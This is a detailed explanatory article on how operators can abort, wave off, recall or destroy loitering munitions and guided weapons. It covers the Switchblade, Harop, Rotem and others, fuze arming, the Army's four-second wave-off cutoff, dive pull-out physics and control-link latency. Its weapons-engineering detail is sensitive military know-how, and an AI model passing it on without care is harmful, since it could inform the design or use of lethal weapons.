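# Abort, wave-off and recall functions in loitering munitions and guided weapons

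## Which weapons can be stopped after launch

Most weapons cannot be controlled once fired or dropped. If a bus pulls up beside the target after an artillery crew has fired, the crew cannot stop or divert the shell. Other weapons remain under a person's control for some or all of their flight. Operators can steer certain missiles off the target. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can circle while searching for a target and then dive into it. Its operator can often pull it out of the dive and send it round again.

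The ability to stop a weapon after launch matters because what the operator sees at the target can change between the order to attack and the impact. A civilian may walk into view, or the vehicle on the screen may turn out to be an ambulance. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel some attacks for reasons like these, but whether they can do so after launch depends first on the weapon's design.

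### The parts of a guided weapon

A guided weapon, unlike an unguided rocket, can change course in the air. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of missile guidance from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains how. The seeker is a sensor that detects the target by its heat, its radio emissions or laser light bouncing off it, and measures the target's direction. A guidance computer works out a course from that measurement. The autopilot then follows the course by moving the control surfaces, the fins that turn the weapon, and keeps the weapon stable while it turns. The loop repeats, with better information each time because the target is closer.

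The fuze sets off the warhead (the explosive charge) on impact or near the target. Some weapons also have a data link, which is a radio, wire or fibre connection that carries video from the weapon to the operator and commands back.

In an ordinary attack, the seeker, autopilot and fins guide the weapon to the target and the fuze detonates the warhead, even if someone has noticed a reason to stop. A person can stop the attack only if they can intervene in this guidance loop, for example through a data link or by aiming the laser beam that the seeker follows.

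The time available to stop a missile also depends on its phase of flight. A missile boosts away from its launcher, flies a midcourse phase, and then makes its attack run in the terminal phase. The midcourse phase is the longest, according to FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*. Palumbo puts the start of the terminal phase anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before the hit.

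### What a person can still do after release

| Weapon | What guides it after release | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells; satellite-guided bombs without a data link | Nothing, or coordinates loaded beforehand | Nothing |
| Fire-and-forget missiles | Their own seeker | Usually nothing |
| Laser-guided bombs and missiles | Laser light reflected from the target | Move the laser |
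| Wire-guided, fibre-guided and radio-guided missiles | Commands from the operator | Steer the missile away |
| Loitering munitions with an operator | Autopilot, plus commands over the data link | Pull out of the attack and circle |

A weapon's sophistication has little to do with its place in this table. Some shells have proximity fuses that sense the target and detonate the shell in the air above it, but CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* groups them with mines as weapons that work without human control after activation. A satellite-guided bomb is far more accurate than a plain shell, but without a link it will fly to its coordinates even if the target has driven away.

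The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), a Washington think tank, describes fire-and-forget missiles as completing the attack sequence on their own after launch. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a radar-homing missile that flies some distance after the pilot launches it, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises this sequence, and the radar may turn out to be on top of a school. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted by CNAS (2023), compares homing munitions to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The table includes the word "usually" because some missiles receive target updates from outside during midcourse, which leaves the launching side some influence until the missile's own seeker takes over.

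With laser guidance, the seeker follows reflected light, so the person or aircraft aiming the beam largely selects the target. Palumbo makes the same point about every weapon that homes on energy from an outside source. If the laser beam moves to an empty field, the weapon will try to follow it there, as far as its fins and the remaining distance allow. Control is more direct still with wire, fibre and radio command guidance, because the steering orders themselves come from outside the weapon.

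Unlike all of these, a loitering munition can deliberately miss its target and stay in the air. A missile that turns away from its target has to come down somewhere within seconds, whereas a loitering munition can use its motor and its wings or rotors to go back to circling.

### Abort, recall, retargeting and self-destruction

The everyday phrase "calling off a weapon" covers four separate functions, and a weapon can have one of them without the others.

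An abort is any action after launch that keeps an attack from being completed. A wave-off is an abort in which the operator pulls a munition out of its attack run and the munition keeps flying. The operator can then recommit it, which means ordering a new attack on the same target or a different one. Naval aviators first used the term "wave-off" for landings on aircraft carriers, where a landing signal officer stood on the deck with paddles and guided each incoming plane. *The Cut*, a Naval History and Heritage Command note on a piece of Second World War art, explains that if the approach looked wrong, the officer signalled a wave-off and the pilot climbed to go around again.

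A recall brings a launched weapon back or lands it safely elsewhere. Most weapons with a wave-off have no recall. The Switchblade 300, for example, is a small American loitering munition that a soldier launches from a tube. According to *AeroVironment Switchblade* (Parsch, 2024), the operator can cancel its attack until a few seconds before impact, but nobody can recover it. If the battery is running out and no target has appeared, the operator can only destroy the munition in flight.

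Recall needs hardware that designers often leave out. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that the Harop, a large munition, was built without landing gear or a parachute because either would have added cost, complexity and weight, and the weight would have made it fly worse. Only the prototypes had simple landing gear, which let engineers study them after tests. The much smaller Rotem, a quadcopter with two grenades for a warhead, can fly back to its operator to be reloaded and reused. It has separate "Abort" and "Emergency Return Home" modes.

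In-flight retargeting gives a weapon a new target after launch. It can spare the original target, but the warhead still goes off somewhere.

A self-destruct mechanism automatically destroys a munition, while a self-neutralization mechanism automatically makes it inoperable without destroying it. Both mainly address the danger from weapons that fail to explode or never find a target. In command destruct, by contrast, a person sends the order that destroys the weapon in flight. Even a munition with an excellent self-destruct mechanism may have no abort function, in which case its operator could not stop the attack if a civilian approached the target.

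### Harpy and Harop

Early loitering munitions had no operator who could wave them off. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew programs it before launch. The munition then flies by itself to a set area and circles there while its seeker compares radar emissions with a stored database of known air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which draws on Scharre, the human decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and time, and the Harpy picks the particular radar. IAI's brochure for the current version, *HARPY NG* (2025), still describes it as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget".

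The Harpy breaks off its attack and returns to circling if the target radar stops transmitting. This is a kind of abort, but the radar's crew triggers it by switching the radar off, and the Harpy's operator has no part in it. A civilian standing next to a transmitting radar does not cause the munition to abort.

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It shares the Harpy's shape, canisters and much of its ground equipment, but it has a day-and-infrared camera instead of a radar seeker, and a two-way data link with a range of about 200 km. Like the Harpy, it flies itself to a holding area. An operator, who may be watching several Harops at once, then directs one towards the target area, chooses a target in the video and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives. If the target no longer meets the conditions for attack, the operator can abort and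 use the same munition again within its nine-hour endurance. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists "attack and abort capability" as a selling point, and IAI said in an earlier press release that the function is meant to avoid collateral damage.

Bode and Watts identify four points at which a person can control a loitering munition. The operator sets the loitering area, can change the flight path on the way, inspects the target by eye before authorising the strike, and can in principle wave the attack off. Only the first clearly applies to the Harpy.

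Nearly all the detail about the Harop comes from its maker, IAI. The Aviationist thanks IAI for help with its article, and Bode and Watts say they could not verify when militaries run either the Harpy or the Harop in autonomous or manual mode. The two weapons also differ less than the brochures suggest, because the Harpy gained a data link add-on for choosing targets remotely in the early 2000s.

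A later IAI product, the Mini Harpy, carries both kinds of seeker. IAI offers it with an operator in control or fully autonomous "as an option", and says it can abort and re-attack. According to The Aviationist, the operator can break off the attack at any stage in either mode, even when the munition has found the radar by itself. So a weapon can select its own target and still be aborted, provided it has a working link to someone who is watching.

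Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the usual terms for human control of a weapon. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person's input before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. An abort function therefore separates "on the loop" from "out of the loop". Scharre and Horowitz add that the labels mean little unless the task is specified. The Harop illustrates this, since it navigates with hardly any human input but attacks only on a human order.

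### The Bode and Watts catalogue

Manufacturers now normally advertise the arrangement used in the Harop. The best public evidence for this is a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions that Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway, University of London, compiled for their report. The munitions come from companies in ten states, and at least 16 states have acquired one or more. Eight of the 24 come from Israel and four from the United States. Thirteen are mainly for use against people and unarmoured vehicles, eight against armour and three against radars. Each entry records the munition's range, sensors and warhead, how far its flight and attack are automated, and the operator's role.

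Bode and Watts found that makers advertise most of the 24 weapons as having a human in the loop, meaning an operator must designate or confirm the target before a strike. A majority also have an "abort/wave-off" function, according to advertising or other descriptions. All 24 appear to navigate by themselves to some degree, and at least eight appear to have software for recognising targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that manufacturers accept human approval of each target as the standard, but that many of the same weapons seem to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without it.

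These are counts of models, so they don't show how many munitions of each kind armies fire. The list includes weapons that never entered service, such as the cancelled Fire Shadow. Russia has used Iran's Shahed-136 widely in Ukraine, but the list omits it, partly for lack of data and partly because analysts dispute whether it is a loitering munition.

The larger weakness is the source material. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) is based on brochures, government releases, press reports and social media. Watts and Bode did not watch tests or use the weapons, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. Manufacturers have reasons to slant what they publish. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 quadcopter as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that the weapon might have attacked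 fighters in Libya without a link to an operator, and STM's later material describes the strike as performed entirely by the operator. Outsiders can learn very little about what the weapon can do from this change in advertising.

Even an accurate brochure would leave out most of what decides whether an abort works in practice, including the unit's rules for firing, the operator's training, and how many munitions the operator is watching. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. Bode and Watts worry that such an operator would have almost no time to judge any single target, and the summary from the University of Southern Denmark's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* warns that operators may not always be able to verify targets by eye before an attack. Bode and Watts also recommend that states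 release more information about the quality of operators' control, including the level and type of their training.

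## How an operator calls off a loitering munition

The Switchblade 300 has the best-documented wave-off of any loitering munition, because both US Army officials and its maker, AeroVironment, have described it. In August 2015 William Nichols, who headed the Army's programme for weapons of this class, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the missile pulls out of its dive if the operator pulls back on the joystick about four seconds or more before detonation. The operator can then aim it at another target or detonate it in the air, but either choice uses up the missile.

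In the Statecraft interview *How to Produce a Kamikaze Drone*, Chris Anderson, a programme manager who helped bring the Switchblade into the Army, describes how soldiers used it. GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* reproduces the Army's January 2022 technical requirements for this class of weapon. AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, for a small aircraft that can switch between diving and circling, gives the most detail on the mechanics of the attack, but the missile in service may differ from the designs in the patent.

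### Launch and flight out

A soldier stands the launch tube on its bipod and fires the missile. Its wings swing out and a propeller drives it. The Army requires that one soldier be able to carry, launch and fly the weapon, and that it be ready within two minutes.

The fuze keeps the warhead safe during launch, when the crew is right beside it. *Fully Resettable MEMS Safe/Arm with Lock and Slider Position Feedback* (Jean and Chen, 2020), a set of slides from a US Navy laboratory, shows the usual mechanical arrangement. A barrier called an interrupter sits between the detonator's sensitive explosive and the rest of the charge, and keeps the main charge from exploding if the detonator goes off by accident. The interrupter moves aside, arming the warhead, only after the munition is a safe distance from the crew. Electronic fuzes have no moving barrier and need a high voltage to fire.

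The US military limits the probability of early arming to one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves its tube and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance, according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024).

The operator has little to do during the flight out. In Anderson's example of a mortar attack on an American outpost, a radar tracks the incoming round and calculates where it came from. The soldiers enter those coordinates and launch the Switchblade, which flies there at top speed and starts to circle. The Army requires that one control unit be able to hand a missile in flight to another, so the person who calls off an attack may not be the person who launched it.

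### Search and choice of target

The munition now holds its circle by itself while the operator studies the video. In AeroVironment's patent, the aircraft banks as it turns, which points a camera on its side at the ground in the middle of the circle. The operator can watch a building and its surroundings for some time and see whether civilians are near a possible target. In Anderson's example, the operator checks that the men below still have the mortar, or that it is visible as they load it into their truck.

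A wave-off can protect bystanders only if the operator sees them. The Army sets threshold requirements, which a weapon must meet, and objective requirements, which the Army would like it to meet. The daytime threshold is that an operator whose missile is 100 metres up can recognise a person 250 metres away. The night threshold is only that the operator can recognise a vehicle, such as a car or pickup, at 200 metres. Recognising people at night is an objective. A munition could therefore meet the night threshold without reliably showing the operator a person standing beside the vehicle.

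Once the operator has identified a target, a tracker can lock on to it, whether it is fixed or moving, and guide the missile in, according to C4ISRNET. The current model uses a touch-screen tablet, and AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*, lists "Tap-to-Target guidance", wave-off and the ability to recommit.

The operator may not need anyone's permission to attack. Mortar crews normally need clearance to fire, since they may not be able to see where the rounds will land. Anderson's unit persuaded the director of an Army training centre to classify the Switchblade as a direct-fire weapon, like a rifle, arguing that the operator is looking at the target. It also pointed out that a rifleman, unlike a Switchblade operator, cannot wave off the shot. The classification lets one soldier decide both whether to attack and whether to stop.

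### The dive

The operator then commits the missile to the attack. In the patent, the aircraft leaves its circle at a "commit point", switches from its side camera to its nose camera, and steers itself towards the target. Because it is descending, it may cut power to the propeller, which also makes it quieter. The operator watches and can still adjust the attack. On the Switchblade 300, the operator can change the warhead's detonation height while the missile is in flight.

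When the munition switches from circling to diving, the operator could lose sight of the target just when they most need to see it. In its data sheet for the current model, AeroVironment claims continuous identification of the target as the missile commits to the attack. The company also claims that its 2025 edition adds a choice of three attack angles and direct attack from the circling path.

The warhead is presumably armed by this stage, since a requirement to disarm it on wave-off would make little sense otherwise. The Army's list does not state when arming occurs.

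### Breaking off and circling again

In AeroVironment's design, the onboard processor checks throughout the dive for a command to break off. When the command arrives, the processor moves the control surfaces to pull the nose up and runs the propeller. The aircraft loses some energy to drag during the dive, so it needs the battery-powered propeller to return to its original height.

An ordinary guided bomb can also steer, but only within a cone that narrows as it falls, and it hits the ground whichever path it takes. A loitering munition can climb away until the last few seconds before impact.

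The aircraft can store the position of its commit point and fly back there after breaking off. It arrives facing a direction that lets its camera find the target again, and can notify the operator when it gets there. The operator can then order a second dive at the same target or choose a new one. The patent allows for several such rounds in one flight, although the area the aircraft can reach shrinks as the battery drains.

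The patent also covers two uses of the break-off that have little to do with an operator changing their mind. In one, the operator dives only to get a closer look, then pulls out. A small aircraft's camera has little or no zoom, and the view from the circle may not distinguish one vehicle or person from another. During the dive, the munition is on course to hit something nobody has yet identified, and it will do so if the command to break off fails. Nichols said in 2015 that the Army did not train soldiers to use the Switchblade for reconnaissance, and that its cameras were there to find and hit the target.

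In the other use, the munition breaks off by itself. Software compares successive video frames and ends the dive if the picture changes abruptly, for example when a helicopter flies in between or smoke hides the target. This could prevent some bad strikes, but the software does not check for civilians. A child walking up to the target vehicle might change too few pixels to end the dive, so the operator would still have to notice the child.

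### Why the warhead has to disarm

The Army has a threshold requirement that the missile disarm automatically on wave-off. At that moment the missile has just left its dive and is flying low and fast near the people the operator broke off to protect. The Switchblade's warhead detonates at a set height, so if it stayed armed it might explode as the missile levelled out near the ground. If the missile got away safely, it would go back to circling with a live warhead, possibly above friendly troops. If it then hit a tree or its battery ran out, the armed warhead would fall in an unplanned location.

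Disarming makes it harder to recommit, however, because the warhead has to arm again and many fuzes can arm only once. Some rely on physical signs of launch, such as sudden acceleration, to release their locks, and a munition in flight won't be launched a second time.

Jean and Chen's slides describe one way round this. Their fuze is a chip with a small slider held by two locks, and electrical commands can release the locks, arm the slider, move it back and lock it again. Switches show the position of each part, and the fuze counts as unsafe unless every switch indicates that it is safe. In 2020, one demonstration chip went through more than 500 complete cycles in the laboratory, but the designers had not yet put the chip into a prototype fuze or tested it in the field.

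An electronic fuze may offer a simpler answer. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* says that once such a fuze loses power, it is as safe as when it left the factory. This too is a maker's claim, since Northrop sells these fuzes. GlobalSecurity names Northrop as the supplier of the Switchblade 300's payload, but that does not establish which kind of fuze the missile carries.

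### Recommit or destroy

The Switchblade 300 can fly for about 15 minutes, so an operator who waves off after 12 has about three left to find another target. Anderson describes an operator who has flown the missile almost all the way to a man, sees that he is holding a shovel and not a weapon, and waves off. The operator can then look for someone else to attack or detonate the missile in the air.

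The Army lists command destruct as a threshold requirement, so every weapon of this class must let its operator destroy it in flight. This avoids leaving a warhead on the ground, but the weapon still explodes. Nichols said the Switchblade's pellets travel in the direction the missile is flying, so the operator needs to point it somewhere empty first.

The Army would like a missile that has not attacked anything to come back and fly again, but this is only an objective, and it will accept a missile that can't. This is a reasonable trade for small, cheap missiles, and IAI made the same one with the much larger Harop. However, if a missile can't be recovered and its battery is nearly flat, an operator with no clear target must choose between destroying it and attacking. The Army's list does not address the pressure this might put on the operator to accept a doubtful identification.

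Soldiers practised the sequence before the Switchblade went to war. Anderson's unit trained at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah with missiles that carried no warhead. The operators launched, found a target, circled, dived and waved off, as many times as the battery allowed. On the last run they flew the missile into a net around the target, and AeroVironment reconditioned it and put it back in its tube. They did this with ten or fifteen missiles. The training is good evidence that soldiers could perform the manoeuvre repeatedly, but without warheads it could not test the disarming.

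### The Switchblade 600 and IAI's munitions

AeroVironment gave its larger, anti-armour Switchblade 600 the same function. Seapower, reporting the company's announcement, said the operator can wave it off "at any time" if non-combatants are too close, then attack the same target or another. The 600 can stay in the air for 40 minutes or more, which leaves more time for a second attempt than the 300 does.

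The Army has confirmed part of this. *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live-Fire Exercise* (Ashley, 2025) reports that operators can still wave off a strike if conditions change. The soldiers took a five-day course with the manufacturer before the exercise, which was held at Fort Hood in September 2025. One operator said that after locking on to a target "you can adjust right up until impact". He was talking about making sure of a hit, not about waving off, and small corrections to the aim can continue after it is too late for the munition to climb away.

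IAI makes a similar promise for the 45-kilogram Mini Harpy. Lappin, in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, quotes the company as offering control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". This can't be literally true of a winged aircraft diving at the ground because, as AeroVironment's patent explains, the wings cannot turn the aircraft fast enough to miss when it is close to impact. An IAI official quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* was more careful about the Harop, saying that it can abort "seconds before striking".

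The Harop's sequence resembles the Switchblade's, but the operator can wait much longer. The Harop can fly for nine hours, so if it breaks off an attack early in its flight, it can circle for many hours before it has to strike. It is also much larger to dispose of, with a 15-kilogram warhead. IAI's public material describes the abort and the return to circling, but there is no Israeli counterpart to the Army's list with a rule on disarming. It is therefore hard for outsiders to establish whether a Harop's warhead becomes safe when the operator breaks off.

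### Munitions that can land

Some newer munitions can return and land after an abort, which the Army had only hoped for. Most are small rotorcraft, which can hover and land without a runway or parachute. IAI's Rotem, for example, flies back to its operator. The Aviationist reports that the Rotem's safety mechanism follows MIL-STD-1316E, an edition of the US standard for fuze safety.

Makers and reporters use the word "recoverable" loosely, as with Rafael's Spike Firefly. According to Janes, the company presented it in 2018 as both a munition and a recoverable reconnaissance aircraft. Army Technology's *Spike Firefly* says the operator can cancel an attack in mid-flight and ditch the weapon harmlessly, and that a spare battery can replace the warhead for reconnaissance. From these accounts, the recoverable version may have been the unarmed one. Rafael (2025) is clearer about the successor,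 the L-SPIKE 1x, and calls the munition itself "retrievable and reusable". It also claims that there have been no safety incidents in intensive operational use, but this is hard to assess because Rafael gives no number of flights or recoveries.

Teledyne FLIR, an American company, has published the most about how an armed munition can land safely. Its Rogue 1 takes off and lands vertically. *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Rogue 1 Loitering Munition System at SOF Week* (2024), a company release in ASDNews, describes a mechanical interrupt in the fuze that allows the aircraft to be recovered after an abort. In Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025), a company official says the operator can disarm the munition during or after the flight. After landing, a visual indicator shows that it is safe to approach.

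The indicator matters because a soldier has to pick up the munition after it lands and needs to know that the warhead is safe to handle. A warhead that disarms on wave-off only has to be safe enough to keep flying. The limits on early arming in Redington's briefing cover the outbound flight until the munition is a safe distance from the crew. A returning munition crosses that distance again, and its fuze may have been armed in the meantime.

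*L-297 Loitering Munitions* (Breiner and Ferran, 2024), a report from NATO's munitions-safety centre, found that no existing safety programme fits weapons like this well. Munitions don't normally return, and aircraft that do return go through airworthiness certification. Breiner and Ferran knew of no company that had developed a loitering munition to meet an airworthiness requirement. They proposed treating small expendable types much like other munitions and adding parts of airworthiness certification for larger, more complex ones. The Teledyne official told Shephard that other companies were very interested in how Teledyne had convinced the safety boards.

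| Weapon | Flight time | What the operator can do after an abort | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | About 15 minutes | Choose another target, or detonate it in the air | A US Army official, in C4ISRNET |
| Switchblade 600 | 40 minutes or more | Attack the same target or another | AeroVironment, in Seapower |
| Harop | 9 hours | Return it to circling and attack again | IAI, in The Aviationist |
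| Mini Harpy | 2 hours | Return it to circling and attack again | IAI, in The Aviationist |
| Rotem | 30 minutes | Bring it back for reuse | IAI, in The Aviationist |
| L-SPIKE 1x | 15 minutes when armed | Retrieve and reuse it | Rafael |
| Rogue 1 | 30 minutes | Disarm it, land it and reuse it | Teledyne FLIR, in ASDNews |

Buyers have begun to ask for recovery. The US Marine Corps wanted it in Organic Precision Fires-Light, its programme to give infantry squads a loitering munition. Breaking Defense's *Marines prioritize complimentary mix of loitering munitions with new contract* (2024) reports that the Corps asked for recoverability based on the mission rather than on time, and set no maximum time between recovery and relaunch. Teledyne FLIR and Anduril won production contracts in December 2025, according to Vander Velde's *On the Frontlines of Precision* (2025).

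An independent test of the whole abort sequence, with a live fuze, would be worth more than any of these descriptions. The Marine Corps could have run one during its now-completed operational test of the new munitions. *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light* (Vander Velde, 2026) says the test covered mission planning, deployment, finding and identifying targets, and simulated engagement. It does not mention waving off an attack, disarming a warhead or landing an unused munition, though the Marines may have tested all three without announcing it.

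## How many seconds an operator has

An operator can wave off a strike only by acting early enough. Suppose a munition is diving at a parked truck when a woman steps out from behind it. The camera's picture takes a moment to reach the operator, who then has to notice the woman and decide to abort. The command takes another moment to reach the munition, which keeps losing height as it pulls out of its dive.

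These delays add up. If T is the time between her appearance and the impact, the operator can stop the strike only if

video delay + noticing + deciding + command delay + pull-out < T

where "pull-out" means how long before impact the munition must start to level off.

The last two delays determine the abort cutoff, the last moment an operator can send an abort command that still prevents the strike. If a command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the munition must start its pull-out one second before impact, the cutoff is 1.1 seconds before impact.

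The video delay makes the cutoff come even earlier on the operator's screen, because the screen shows where the munition was a moment ago. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a munition that looks 1.2 seconds from impact is really one second away, and the cutoff has already passed.

### The Army's four seconds

Makers tend to be vague about the cutoff. The exception is the Switchblade 300. Nichols told C4ISRNET in 2015 that its cutoff was four seconds, and the Army's 2022 requirements, as reproduced in GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade*, include the same figure.

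GlobalSecurity's copy has lost its inequality signs. The wave-off line reads "=4 seconds prior to impact". Elsewhere the copy has a flight time of "= 15 minutes" and a set-up time of "=2 minutes", where the Army must have meant at least 15 and at most two, so the sign missing from the wave-off line could be either one. "At least" would mean that the operator must be able to wave off at any time up to four seconds before impact, and "at most" would mean that the cutoff must come four seconds before impact or later. In practice, both readings require a command given four seconds before impact to work, and a missile that could still pull out at two seconds would pass under either.

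The Army first published the requirements for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS), its name for this class of weapon, as an attachment to a call for information from industry. Hughes reported the notice of 19 January 2022 and its requirements in *US Army issues new Sources Sought for an LMAMS loitering weapon system*. HigherGov, a site that republishes government contract notices, has a very similar notice from April 2019, *Request for Information (RFI) for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS)*. Neither Hughes nor HigherGov reproduces the wave-off line, so its exact wording comes only from GlobalSecurity's copy. Nichols's account, given more than six years earlier, supports the number.

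Nichols counted his four seconds from the moment the operator's hand moves, so they include the command delay and the pull-out. They leave out only the video delay and the time the operator takes to notice and decide.

The requirement is a minimum and does not show what a Switchblade achieved in a test. The Army may have set it to match what its existing missile could already do. It had bought the Switchblade 300 in April 2020 to meet the 2019 version of the requirement, according to Hughes, and the 2022 figure matches the one Nichols gave in 2015. The Army also set the objective for wave-off equal to the threshold, so it did not ask makers for anything better than four seconds.

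No comparable figure is public for the larger Switchblade 600, though buyers presumably know it. The Army's 2022 notice, in HigherGov's *Switchblade 600 Missile System*, lists "abort and redirect" among the operator's controls but gives no time. Army Recognition's *US Army armored brigade fires Switchblade 600 loitering munition* says the crew can wave off and recommit "until the terminal phase". Taken literally, this would put the cutoff at the start of the attack run, which contradicts AeroVironment's claim that the operator can wave off at any time.

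### What the operator can recognise before the cutoff

The Switchblade 300's top speed is 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second. At that speed it covers 179 metres in four seconds, so if the operator first recognises a problem at less than that distance, it is too late to abort.

The table gives the time to impact from each of the Army's recognition distances and, in brackets, the time left before the four-second cutoff, at the missile's top speed and at its cruising speed of 63 miles per hour. The distances are slant ranges, measured in a straight line from a missile at an altitude of 100 metres to the person or vehicle on the ground.

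| What the operator recognises | Distance | At 100 mph | At 63 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person by day (threshold) | 250 m | 5.6 s (1.6 s) | 8.9 s (4.9 s) |
| A person by day (objective) | 500 m | 11.2 s (7.2 s) | 17.8 s (13.8 s) |
| A vehicle at night (threshold) | 200 m | 4.5 s (0.5 s) | 7.1 s (3.1 s) |
| A person at night (objective) | 250 m | 5.6 s (1.6 s) | 8.9 s (4.9 s) |

If a missile only just meets the daytime threshold and attacks at full speed, the operator has 1.6 seconds to recognise a person, decide to stop and pull back on the joystick, and the video delay uses up part of that time. At night the operator has half a second. For comparison, American road designers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to see a hazard and start braking.

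A better camera that doubles the recognition distance from 250 to 500 metres more than quadruples the operator's time, from 1.6 seconds to 7.2, because the same four seconds are subtracted at either distance. Seven seconds is long enough to look again, and perhaps to ask the soldier alongside.

Flying slower also gives the operator more time. Neither GlobalSecurity nor C4ISRNET gives the Switchblade's speed in the attack run, and the true figure may lie between the two columns. The cutoff may also change with speed, though the table holds it at four seconds. C4ISRNET gives a dive speed of 100 knots (51.4 metres per second) for the BattleHawk, a rival munition from the American company Textron. If the BattleHawk had the Switchblade's cutoff and met the same recognition minimums, its operator would have 0.9 seconds left before the cutoff after recognising a person by day. At night the cutoff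 would have passed before the operator could recognise the vehicle.

This is a worst case, since the operator has usually seen the target already. In its 2019 notice, the Army expects the operator, other observers or other sensors to identify the target before launch, and the operator may then watch it for several minutes while the munition circles. The seconds in the dive are for catching a change, or a mistake everyone missed earlier, like Anderson's man with the shovel.

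An operator can't call off the strike in response to a change after the cutoff. In four seconds a person walking covers about six metres, a running child about 16, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour about 56. The Army wants the weapon to minimise collateral damage within 30 metres of the target. A car 80 metres away at the cutoff, when the picture looks clear, can be inside those 30 metres when the warhead goes off. To prevent this, the operator has to watch the road as well as the target and guess who is about to arrive. The same problem occurred on a larger scale at Grdelica in Serbia in 1999, when a passenger train reached a bridge while an American guided weapon was already on its way there, and was hit.

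### Pulling out of the dive

A textbook approximation from flight mechanics may explain some of the four seconds. A diving aircraft levels off by producing more lift than it needs to support its weight. The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, so n is 1 in level flight. If n is 3, the wings produce lift equal to three times the weight. One third of that lift cancels gravity, and the rest bends the flight path upwards.

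The path is then roughly part of a circle, with a radius of V²/(g(n − 1)), where V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the aircraft starts at a dive angle γ, the height it loses before it is level is

height lost = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

and the time it takes is Vγ/(g(n − 1)), with the angle in radians.

A Switchblade diving at 45 degrees at its top speed loses about 30 metres of altitude and takes about 1.8 seconds to level off. This example assumes a load factor of 3.

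The munition can start to pull out less than 1.8 seconds before impact, because it is past the target for part of the manoeuvre. At a height of 30 metres in a 45-degree dive, it is 42 metres from the target along its flight path, or 0.9 seconds at this speed. If it starts to pull out there, it passes about nine metres above the target and levels off some 40 metres beyond it, at ground level. A real munition would need to start earlier, because this leaves no clearance for a wall, a tree or the people running away from the truck.

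Even with a generous allowance for clearance, this comes to well under four seconds. The most likely explanations for the difference are that the designers left a safety margin or that the missile turns less sharply than the example assumes. A munition whose wings could produce lift of only 1.5 times its weight would have to start pulling out roughly three to four seconds before impact, which would account for most of the Army's figure. The formula also leaves out the time the control surfaces take to move and any speed the munition gains in the dive. The Army has not publicly explained its number, so these explanations are guesses.

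Speed matters more than any other term, because the height lost grows with its square. At three times the speed, 134 metres per second, the same munition would lose nine times the height, about 270 metres, and take three times as long to level off, about 5.4 seconds. It would have to start pulling out 2.8 seconds before impact, and could not pull out of a dive begun from a height of 250 metres. An operator who recognised a person when the munition was 250 metres away would also be too late to abort, because impact would be less than two seconds away.

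Fast missiles are often built to turn much harder than a small propeller aircraft, which makes up for some of the time the operator loses to their speed. Even so, a fast missile needs a much better camera, a sharper turn, or both to give its operator the few usable seconds that a slow munition can provide with an ordinary camera.

### Delays in the video and the commands

The most detailed public measurements of these delays come from civilian drones. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew the same small drone with the same video and control software over two 5G mobile networks. On a commercial network in Sivas, Türkiye, the video arrived after 78 milliseconds on average, and the round trip from command to acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds. On a private network in Trondheim, Norway, the figures were 43 and 68 milliseconds. The one-way command delay should be about half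 the round trip.

Long delays matter more to a wave-off than the average delay. On the commercial network, the video delay reached 105 milliseconds or more about 5% of the time, and the command round trip reached 150 milliseconds. Mehmood and colleagues measured video delay from when the drone's software had a frame ready, so the full delay between an event and the operator seeing it would be somewhat longer. The flights on the commercial network went no further than 100 metres.

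Delays vary more on Wi-Fi drones. *AirSwarm* (2025) tested a small DJI Tello drone hovering ten metres from its controller. Its video took 175 milliseconds to arrive on average, mostly because the drone has to compress each picture and the computer has to decompress it, and some pictures took 219 milliseconds. Commands took only 26 milliseconds on average because they contain much less data than a video frame. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reported a delay of 48 milliseconds for a camera and goggles used in first-person flying, so the longer delays reflect the choice of equipment as much as any physical limit.

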